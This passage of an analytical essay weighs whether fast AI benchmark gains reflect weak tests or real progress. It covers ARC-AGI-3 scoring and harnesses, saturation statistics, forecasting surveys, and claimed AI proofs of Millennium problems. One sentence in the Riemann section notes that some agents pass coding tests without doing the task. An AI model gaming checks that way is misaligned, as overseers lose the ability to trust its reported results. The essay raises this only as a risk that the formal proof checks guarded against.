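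The foundation's evidence came from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or specify which number stood for which color, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which matches ARC-AGI's color code. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC-AGI material.

That doesn't show how many points the material added to scores. Knowing that 3 means green doesn't reveal that a puzzle requires filling closed shapes. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, and Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure the effect or tell whether developers caused it deliberately.

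Even if they are right, such a model can solve new puzzles of this kind, so it isn't taking a shortcut as BERT did when it relied on the word "not". But it may have needed millions of practice puzzles to learn this, so its score isn't evidence of fast learning. The score accurately measures puzzle-solving, which is a narrower skill than the test's name suggests, but it is a poor measure of intelligence as Chollet defines it.

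### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In one game, cd82, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to copy a small picture in the corner.

The designers took several precautions against shortcuts:

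- Only 25 games are public. The 110 hidden games are harder and mostly work in different ways.
- Apart from the easy opening levels, random key presses should almost never win.
- Two games count as too similar if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate programs.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the model needs a, the model's score for the level is roughly

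score = (h / a)²

with a small bonus for beating the person. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs four times as many gets about 6%. Halving the number of actions therefore quadruples the score, which can make steady improvement look sudden. Later levels count for more.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a human score of 100%, which means that at least two of about ten testers finished each game. Few people would score 100% individually. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the easier, public games in 42% of attempts (145 of 342). ARC Prize also changed the human baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median of those who finished it, which raised scores by about half a point.

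When the ARC-AGI-3 games came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score among leading models, at 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that these two slightly newer models often mistook a new game for a familiar one, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions on the wrong rules. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had noticed by its sixth action that the bucket turned and could pour paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished it.

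### The same model with two scores

Some of these failures came from the test software. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had settled an open problem in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced the low score partly to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could then see its earlier actions without the reasons for them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026).

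OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and had the model condense old messages instead of losing them. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also finished all six levels of cd82, a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official harness. Chollet told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept this if the settings and costs were reported.

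The foundation now tests models in two ways. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. This allows a fair comparison between companies and tests whether a model can decide for itself what to remember. The "provider adapter" uses the memory features that the model's developer built for it, which shows what the model can do with the tools its customers have. It is also closer to the human test, since people could remember what they were thinking from one move to the next.

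All scores in the table are for the semi-private games. Some come from the foundation's publications, including ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Results*, and Faisal reports the others.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
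| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

News reports in September often compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) objects that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a gain of 55 points in two months on a test designed to block the shortcuts that might have explained it.

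The adapter made an even bigger difference than reasoning. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, far above its best score without the adapter. The adapter contains no hints about the games, but some other harnesses help only with particular games. One harness, developed on three public games, raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but left it at 0% on a different one. For this reason the foundation ignores scores on the public games, including the 99% that Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

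Astra also learned the games in fewer moves than people did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That median covers only people who finished the level, which makes it harder to beat. But the testers had little reason to limit their moves, because they earned a $5 bonus for solving a game however many they took. Astra was also more expensive, at $18,817 for its best run, or about $340 per game, while people cost about $13 per attempt plus the bonus.

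### Could developers have trained for version 3?

ARC-AGI-3 answers part of the January argument. Practice on the public games helps less than practice on the old puzzles did, because the hidden games work differently from the public ones. In the early failures, the models kept applying the rules of Breakout and Tetris, which suggests that knowing many games did not remove the need to learn a new one.

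Two models also scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 than on ARC-AGI-2. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In October Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 57.5% and 0.4%. If high scores on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles had reflected a general ability to learn, these models should have found ARC-AGI-3's games easier. But ARC-AGI-3 also tests exploration and memory, and GPT-5.6 did not retain its reasoning between moves, so overfitting to the puzzles isn't the only explanation.

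The design can't prevent a developer from building thousands of its own instruction-free games and training a model on them. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges this risk and says the official leaderboard will discount such preparation as far as possible. However, the foundation can't inspect the training data of commercial models. OpenAI was clearly paying attention to the benchmark, since it published its work on the harness five weeks before GPT-6 Astra's results, but that isn't evidence that it trained on similar games.

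The company Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system it had prepared for these games. So a high score doesn't require a general-purpose model, although the commercial models that lead the table weren't built to play games. The foundation regards Astra's results as meaningful progress towards generalization, but it said from the start, and again in September, that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which are often missing in real life.

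The speed at which scores rose matters more to the weak-tests explanation than whether Astra is generally intelligent. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about one, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months with the provider adapter. Either models were getting better at unfamiliar tasks, or developers had learned to prepare them for each new format within months. Even that preparation had to produce a model that could win games it had never seen.

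The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Leading models will probably score badly on it at first, because the foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for models.

### Hard questions written by experts

Other designers have relied on difficult questions. On GPQA's science questions, skilled people from other fields scored 34% even with a web search, while specialists in the right field scored 65%. GPT-4 scored 39% in late 2023. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 92% on the Diamond set, the test's most carefully checked questions. Searchable answers can't explain that rise, but GPQA is public and multiple-choice, so models may have seen leaked answers or guessed correctly.

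Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, has 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields. The organizers rejected questions that leading models could answer, and early scores were below 10%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 37.5% without tools in November 2025. This selection method also favors questions with wrong stored answers, because models nearly always fail them. The research group FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions.

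Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of new, mostly unpublished problems written by mathematicians. A computer can check the answers, which are very hard to guess. Leading models solved less than 2% in November 2024 and about 40% of the main set a year later. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to most of the problems, so Epoch AI withheld some from it. Open problems avoid this difficulty because no one has the solutions in advance. In 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

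## What do shrinking times to saturation show?

The first version of ARC-AGI lasted about five years, the second about one year, and the third about six months. Many researchers see the same trend across AI benchmarks, and some take it as a sign that the tests are weak. But a test can also saturate quickly because models are improving fast, because its questions are similarly hard, or because models could already solve many of them when it came out.

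### From decades to months

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) plotted record scores on popular benchmarks over time and showed that models had once taken decades to reach human scores, but routinely did so within a few years on newer tests. GLUE's designers had described solving their test as "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods", yet it saturated within a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that tests meant to stay hard for years were saturating in months.

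The table combines these accounts with figures from *Dynatask* (2022), a later paper about the Dynabench platform, and results from earlier sections.

| Benchmark | What it tests | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | Several years |
| Switchboard | Telephone speech | Several years |
| ImageNet | Photographs | Several years |
| SQuAD, GLUE, SuperGLUE | Language | About a year each |
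| MMLU (2020) | Academic subjects | Two and a half years to come within 4 points of experts |
| MATH (2021) | Contest mathematics | About four years to reach 98–99% |
| GPQA Diamond (2023) | Graduate-level science | About a year to pass experts |

The clearest drop in time to saturation came before 2020. The trend since then has been mixed, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam had reached only 38.3% after about a year. MATH and MMLU, the tests on which forecasters made their worst errors, took longer to saturate than GLUE.

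The time to saturation also depends on the end point chosen. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o3 passed the expert score of 81.2% in late 2024, and the record reached 93% in 2025. But Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says GPQA had "remarkable staying power" before it saturated. These accounts are compatible because a test can still rank models after they have all overtaken people.

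### Choices behind the charts

Stanford HAI's main chart compares AI with people on 11 benchmarks, including ImageNet, MMLU, MATH and GPQA Diamond. Other results in the same report are much weaker. In March 2026 the best model read analog clocks correctly about half the time, compared with 90% for people, and robots succeeded at only 12% of household tasks. A chart that included more tests of this kind would show slower progress.

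Epoch AI argues that most reasoning benchmarks have been text-only, easy to grade, and made up of tasks that an expert can do within hours. Models have now largely mastered such tests, but not those that lack one of these features. For example, when Epoch AI's staff photographed the numbered parts of an IKEA kit and asked models which step of the manual first used each part, the best models scored around 40%. Some other tests, such as those that measure how much a model can speed up a program, have no fixed maximum score.

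Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, avoided picking a few famous tests. They collected results for 3,765 language and vision benchmarks and sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape:

- 460 curves (43%) rose fairly steadily.
- 378 (35%) came close to their highest value early and then barely rose.
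- 241 (22%) stayed nearly flat for a long time and then jumped.

Early saturation was therefore common but not typical. But the survey excluded any test that models had solved within months, because a curve needed at least five record scores spread over at least a year. Its data came from a website that held only about a third of all record results. The researchers also measured each curve against the best score anyone had reported, so a test that people abandoned at 70% could look the same as one that models had solved.

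"Human level" is no more definite. On a sample of MATH problems, a student who disliked mathematics scored 40% and an Olympiad gold medalist scored 90%. Minerva passed the student's score in June 2022, little more than a year after the test came out, but a year after Minerva the best model was still 20 points below the medalist's.

Some charts also rescale the scores. Stanford HAI divides each record by a human baseline and describes performance on SWE-bench Verified as close to 100% in 2025, but the leaderboard in the same report has a top score of 76.8% as of February 2026. With a human baseline of 80%, for example, a score of 76.8% would appear as 96%. Part of the difference may also arise because the leaderboard runs every model in the same simple harness.

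Faulty questions make it hard to know the highest achievable score. Stanford HAI reports that 42% of GSM8K's questions are invalid, which would make a high score nearly meaningless. But its chart labels the figure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that proved faulty. If so, the share for the whole test would be much lower.

### Why speed alone is ambiguous

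The S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used to relate scores to ability also gives the time a test should last. With slope a, ability C and difficulty D, the score is 10% when a(C − D) is −2.197 and 90% when it is +2.197. Ability must therefore rise by 4.39/a between the two. If the best models' ability rises by r units a year, the climb takes

years from 10% to 90% = 4.39 / (a × r)

Ho and colleagues estimated r at about 0.55. The table shows what happens when either the slope or the pace of progress doubles.

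| Slope (a) | Ability gained per year (r) | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 2.0 |

In the second row, the test's questions are more alike in difficulty, while in the third, progress is twice as fast. Someone who saw only this test's scores could not tell the two cases apart.

On Ho and colleagues' scale, which compares models across many tests, the best models' ability rose in roughly a straight line, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. The calculation did not use dates, so it did not force this result. If progress was that steady, tests must have reached saturation faster because their scores rose more steeply with ability or because they came out later relative to the models.

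This doesn't mean practical progress was steady. Ho and colleagues estimate that a gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a doubling every four or five months in the length of tasks that models can complete. Their estimate relies on models up to 2025 and mostly recent benchmarks, so it does little to explain why models saturated GLUE so much faster than MNIST.

The starting score matters as much as the slope. With a slope of 4 and ability rising by 0.55 a year, a test on which the best model first scores 2% takes 2.8 years to reach 90%. If the first score is 50%, it takes one year. Designers have a reason to want initial scores above zero, because a test that every model fails can't be used to tell which model is better. The best initial score on WinoGrande was 79%, and GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, though lucky guesses contributed to both.

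Kiela and colleagues' chart doesn't show such differences, because it plots the first score on every test at −1 and the human score at 0. Suppose people score 90% on two tests, and the first model scores are 20% on one and 80% on the other. Both tests start at −1, although models need to gain 70 points on the first and only 10 on the second to reach the human score.

Neither a steep curve nor a high starting score inflates the results, because the models can really answer the questions.

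### Why S-curves surprise forecasters

An S-shaped curve can also mislead a forecaster about a test with no flaws. With the same slope and pace of progress, a score that starts at 2% rises to 16% after one year, 62% after two and 94% after three. After the first year, a forecaster who expects the same gain again will predict about 29%, less than half the actual score. A forecaster who repeats this method after the second year will predict 100% for the third, which is too high.

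The MATH forecast for 2022 was far too low, and Steinhardt's for 2023 was slightly too high. But the curve can't fully explain the first error, because new methods caused much of the jump in scores.

The same problem affects statistical models. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are, because most available scores come from the flat start of the curve. They also say forecasting is especially hard before the steep part begins.

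### A study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues studied what makes benchmarks saturate. They selected 60 text-only benchmarks, mostly from developers' own reports, and 23 researchers recorded features such as each benchmark's age, size, format and known flaws. They call a benchmark "stagnated" rather than saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable but still well below the highest achievable score, because a new kind of model may pull ahead. They give ARC-AGI-1 as an example.

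To measure saturation, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. They first estimate how much the difference between the two could vary by chance (its standard error, SE):

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

Here m is the "effective" number of questions. They then divide the gap by this error and turn the result into an index between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

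An index near 1 means the gap is tiny compared with the likely error. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as highly saturated if its index is at least 0.7. By this standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9.

The result depends heavily on m. Ordinarily m would be the number of questions, n, but the study uses the square root of n by default so that the largest benchmarks don't look unsaturated merely because of their size. Its benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands.

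Suppose the best model scores 0.90 and the fifth-best 0.88 on a test with 400 questions. The default treats the test as if it had 20 questions, so the standard error is 0.099, R is 0.20 and the index is 0.96, which counts as very high saturation. With all 400 questions, the standard error is 0.022, R is 0.90 and the index is 0.44, which counts as moderate.

Akhtar and colleagues published worked figures for five benchmarks. The last column of the table shows the index recalculated with m equal to the full number of questions.

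| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Published index | Index with all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |

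Only LiveBench still counts as highly saturated, and it barely qualifies. The top models scored about 79% on it, so by the study's definition it had probably stagnated. The index can't distinguish stagnation from saturation because it uses the best score so far in place of the highest achievable one.

The ranking of the 60 benchmarks by saturation changed little when the researchers used every question (the rank correlation was 0.92). But only 11 benchmarks kept the same rating on the study's five-level scale, which runs from very low to very high. Using every question increases m, which always lowers the index, so the other 49 must have moved down. No more than 25 benchmarks would still count as highly saturated, even if all 11 that stayed were rated "high" and all 14 rated "very high" dropped just one level, and the real number is probably much smaller.

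Using every question isn't clearly right either, because it ignores other sources of error, such as differences in prompts and variation between repeated runs. A low index also doesn't prove that the top models differ. On MATH-500, the gap between them is 1.4 standard errors even with all 500 questions, below the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance. The study's figure of "nearly half" depends as much on the choice of formula as on the state of the benchmarks, so the study is a better guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than to how many are saturated.

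### Public and private tests

If leaked questions were raising scores, hidden tests should take longer to saturate than public ones. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between the two groups and concluded that secrecy alone doesn't protect a test from saturation.

But their sample included 56 public benchmarks and only 4 private ones, too few to rule out a large effect. If 4 benchmarks were drawn at random from the 60, there would be about a 6% chance that none were highly saturated. So even if none of the private benchmarks had been highly saturated, chance would have remained a plausible explanation.

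Individual hidden tests are more informative. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 keep most of their problems hidden, yet scores on both rose steeply within a year. Fast gains therefore don't require public answers, though developers can still practice on similar tasks.

### Flaws, expert questions and age

If weak tests explain fast progress, flawed benchmarks should also be more saturated than others. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks, and those 40 were more saturated than the other 20. But they were also older, at 51.5 months on average compared with 30.9. Models have had more time to improve on older tests, critics have had more time to find mistakes in them, and their designers may have worked less carefully. The problems also included both leaks, which raise scores, and errors in the answer key, which usually lower them.

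Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Experts may leave fewer unintended clues to the answers, or they may write harder questions. The study cited ARC-AGI as one example of a durable expert-made test, but the first two versions of ARC-AGI have since effectively saturated.

Several other results fit poorly with the idea that shortcuts drive saturation:

- The 28 benchmarks with fixed answer options were about as saturated as the 31 that required free answers, and the two groups were of similar age. If hints in the options were a major source of points, the first group should have saturated sooner.
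- The 14 benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly from the other 46, although repeated patterns should be easier to exploit.
- Benchmarks that appeared more often in developers' reports were no more saturated once the researchers allowed for age. Heavy tuning for the most visible tests should have produced a difference.

These comparisons use small groups, and the index measures how close the top scores are, not how quickly they rose. The comparisons are stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

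Test size had one of the clearest effects, with larger tests less saturated, but part of this effect comes from the formula itself. If the test with scores of 0.90 and 0.88 had 40,000 questions instead of 400 and the scores stayed the same, its index would fall from 0.96 to 0.66, and it would no longer count as highly saturated.

Age was the other main factor in the researchers' combined analysis, although the simple trend was weak and not statistically significant. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference may reflect the gradual overfitting that Akhtar and colleagues suspect, but it would also appear if models were simply improving.

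Young tests were nearly as saturated as old ones after less than half the time, which is some evidence that tests now saturate faster. But the study mostly chose benchmarks that developers still reported and that had up-to-date leaderboards. Researchers tend to stop using a test once every model passes it, so the sample would be missing many old tests that saturated.

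## Did forecasters also miss milestones that no test shortcut could explain?

Forecasts of events outside the benchmarks can distinguish weak tests from fast progress better than the time benchmarks took to saturate. If weak tests alone misled forecasters, their predicted dates for these events should be about right or too early.

### What makes a milestone hard to exploit

New problems, such as those set each year for the International Mathematical Olympiad, protect against memorization. Outside judges make it harder for a developer to choose a flattering test or a lenient grader. Customer payments don't depend on an answer key. A firm that pays $1,000 a month for a coding assistant can cancel if the code doesn't work.

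Each protection has gaps. A developer can train a model on thousands of old Olympiad problems, a polished picture can fool a judge who doesn't open the file behind it, and customers may respond to advertising or low prices. But the flaws that inflated some benchmark scores, leaked questions and giveaway words, can't produce a new proof or attract a paying customer.

### Olympiad gold

AI systems performed at gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, superforecasters had given that outcome only a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Both groups had given higher odds to the scores that models reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, although the weak-tests explanation implies that those scores should have surprised them more than the Olympiad result.

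This is a single event, and it isn't independent of the MATH result, since both involve contest mathematics. Someone who underestimated how fast models would learn mathematics would have missed both. But a flaw in MATH would not have caused that mistake about progress.

Forecasts then improved, as they had for MATH. The systems that reached gold level in 2025 all failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that AI had about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem in that year's Olympiad. In July several systems earned a perfect score of 42.

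### What experts expected of the Millennium problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, known as the Millennium problems. Mathematicians had solved one of them by 2025. That year the Forecasting Research Institute used LEAP, its monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, to ask how likely AI was to solve one of the remaining six or substantially assist in solving one.

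LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts made in August and September 2025 by 277 experts, who were computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers. Their median forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. But the experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

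These medians are close to what history alone would suggest. If solutions arrive at random at an average rate of one every 25 years, the chance of at least one in t years is

P = 1 − e^(−t/25)

The formula gives 9% by the end of 2027 (about 2.3 years from September 2025), 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. So the experts' forecasts for 2027 and 2030 roughly match what would happen if mathematicians continued at their old pace and AI helped with every solution. Only the forecast for 2040 implies much acceleration.

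Experts with low forecasts gave several reasons:

- Olympiad problems are meant for gifted students and yield to known techniques in an afternoon. A Millennium problem can take up an entire career without a solution.
- Models could apply known techniques to get new results, but top mathematicians would have found those results very easy. A Millennium problem would need new concepts, and perhaps a new kind of AI.
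- Only one of the seven problems had fallen in 25 years.
- The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and the only award so far took more than seven.

The last reason has to do with the award process. Forecasters who thought the question required an award would have given 2027 a low chance whatever they believed about AI's abilities, so the 10% figure is weaker evidence of a misjudgment. An award requirement matters much less for 2040, and the median expert still gave a 40% chance that AI would make no such contribution by then.

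Experts with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. He turned out to mean the Navier–Stokes problem.

Forecasters on the public site Metaculus were cautious too. In November 2025, the forecast for *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) stood at 38%, based on 230 people. A stricter question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024), required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Its median forecast was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered.

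### What happened in 2026

AI had already settled smaller open problems when, in May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians had not known whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which is called a singularity. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a singularity in a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth external force. A vortex spirals inward and grows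 longer and thinner, spinning ever faster while its total energy stays finite.

OpenAI started on September 1 by giving its agents all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it. One group of nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem by finding a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. Its coding agent collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on. About 88 hours after the start, a group of around 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

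OpenAI's own researchers were surprised. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value. For example, there are 168 primes below 1,000, while the standard formula predicts about 178.

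Two Millennium problems were solved within 15 months of the LEAP survey, in which the median expert gave a 10% chance that even one would be solved by 2027. Events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen, and the two proofs aren't independent, since both came from the newest generation of models. But the second proof arrived more than a year before the end of 2027, so this wasn't a near miss that depended on the deadline, as Minerva's record on MATH was.

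### Could a shortcut explain the proofs?

The Navier–Stokes result did resemble a shortcut in one way. The Clay Institute's wording allows an external force on the fluid, and most experts leave it out because they assume it makes no difference. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to use it. Some mathematicians might therefore say that AI had solved the problem only through a loophole, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*.

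Charles Fefferman, who wrote the institute's official description of the problem, had no such complaint. He told Quanta Magazine, in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), that he was thrilled, and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The loophole mattered only until November, when Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had made heavy use of AI to find a Navier–Stokes singularity without an external force.

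The agents also depended on published human ideas. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had built singularities from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution. Adding the layers produced the singularity but also made the external force too irregular to meet the institute's conditions. The agents, which could read a stored copy of the internet, had to find layers that added up to a smooth force. Human mathematicians also build on earlier papers, but this reliance makes the proof weaker evidence of original strategy than of the ability to finish a very hard argument.

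A possible leak is harder to assess. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's tools, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their drafts. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work, but it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Even if it had, the drafts could not have contained the answer, because the pair had only a verified result on the Euler equations and an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes.

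OpenAI tried many problems and succeeded on one, but that doesn't matter much either. Although reporting only the best of many attempts would inflate a benchmark score, failed attempts don't make a valid proof invalid.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the danger was that the software might have accepted something other than a proof, just as some agents pass a coding test without doing the task. Nobody could read all 17 million lines of code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

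- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement and not an easier one that looks like it.
- Several independent programs checked the logic. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

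The last check used a copy of the proof that could not run any code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could have tampered with the checkers. Rubinstein (2026) separately confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. These checks were more thorough than those most benchmark scores have had.

### The survey that got benchmarks right and revenue wrong

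Mathematics is close to what some benchmarks measure. Revenue is further from it, and the survey on AI progress in 2025 covered both. The website AI Digest recruited its 421 participants mostly through X and a newsletter. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025, with figures from Epoch AI. Many also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and the last column shows how often it did.

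| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
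| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were close or moderately off, some too high and others too low. The worst benchmark error was on Cybench, partly because some participants expected developers to avoid reporting high scores that might alarm the public. The revenue forecast was about half the true figure. Participants expected 44% of the actual rise in revenue, compared with 57% of the rise on Cybench, and their ranges for revenue were the least reliable of all.

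The weak-tests explanation predicts nearly the opposite, with forecasts too low for the benchmarks but not for revenue.

The forecasters' accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck, because two opposite errors roughly canceled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before that announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it.

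The participants were also unusual. Most of those who had worked in or studied AI had five years of experience or less, and half of all participants expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. A more skeptical group would probably have forecast lower benchmark scores, so the survey is weak evidence that forecasters in general had learned to predict them. The same bias strengthens the revenue finding, because even people who expected an enormous impact from AI guessed too low.

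Some participants may have misread the revenue question. It concerned annualized revenue, which is December's revenue multiplied by 12, and for a growing company this exceeds the total for the year. Cotra, who placed third in the survey, admitted in Planned Obsolescence that she had read it as the total for the year. Her forecast of about $17 billion was very close to the companies' total revenue for 2025, but she doubts that the mistake affected it, since she had simply multiplied the survey's starting figure by the growth she expected. Of the 33 participants who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly meant annualized revenue and only two clearly meant the total for the year.

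The starting figure of $4.7 billion was a bigger problem. It relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024, and the correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $21.8 billion from the correct starting figure, so the outdated number explains about 40% of the error. The remaining $8.6 billion comes from underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year.

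Revenue depends on prices and marketing as well as on what models can do, and high benchmark scores may have persuaded some customers to buy. One year's revenue from three companies therefore can't show how fast models improved. But it does show that forecasters could be too cautious about AI even when they weren't predicting test scores.

Another set of questions also used no benchmark, but the outcomes depended on OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models are, with no outside judge. Participants estimated the chance that each rating would rise in 2025, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, though many participants had doubted that models could give people with little training meaningful help with such weapons.

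### Milestones that came late

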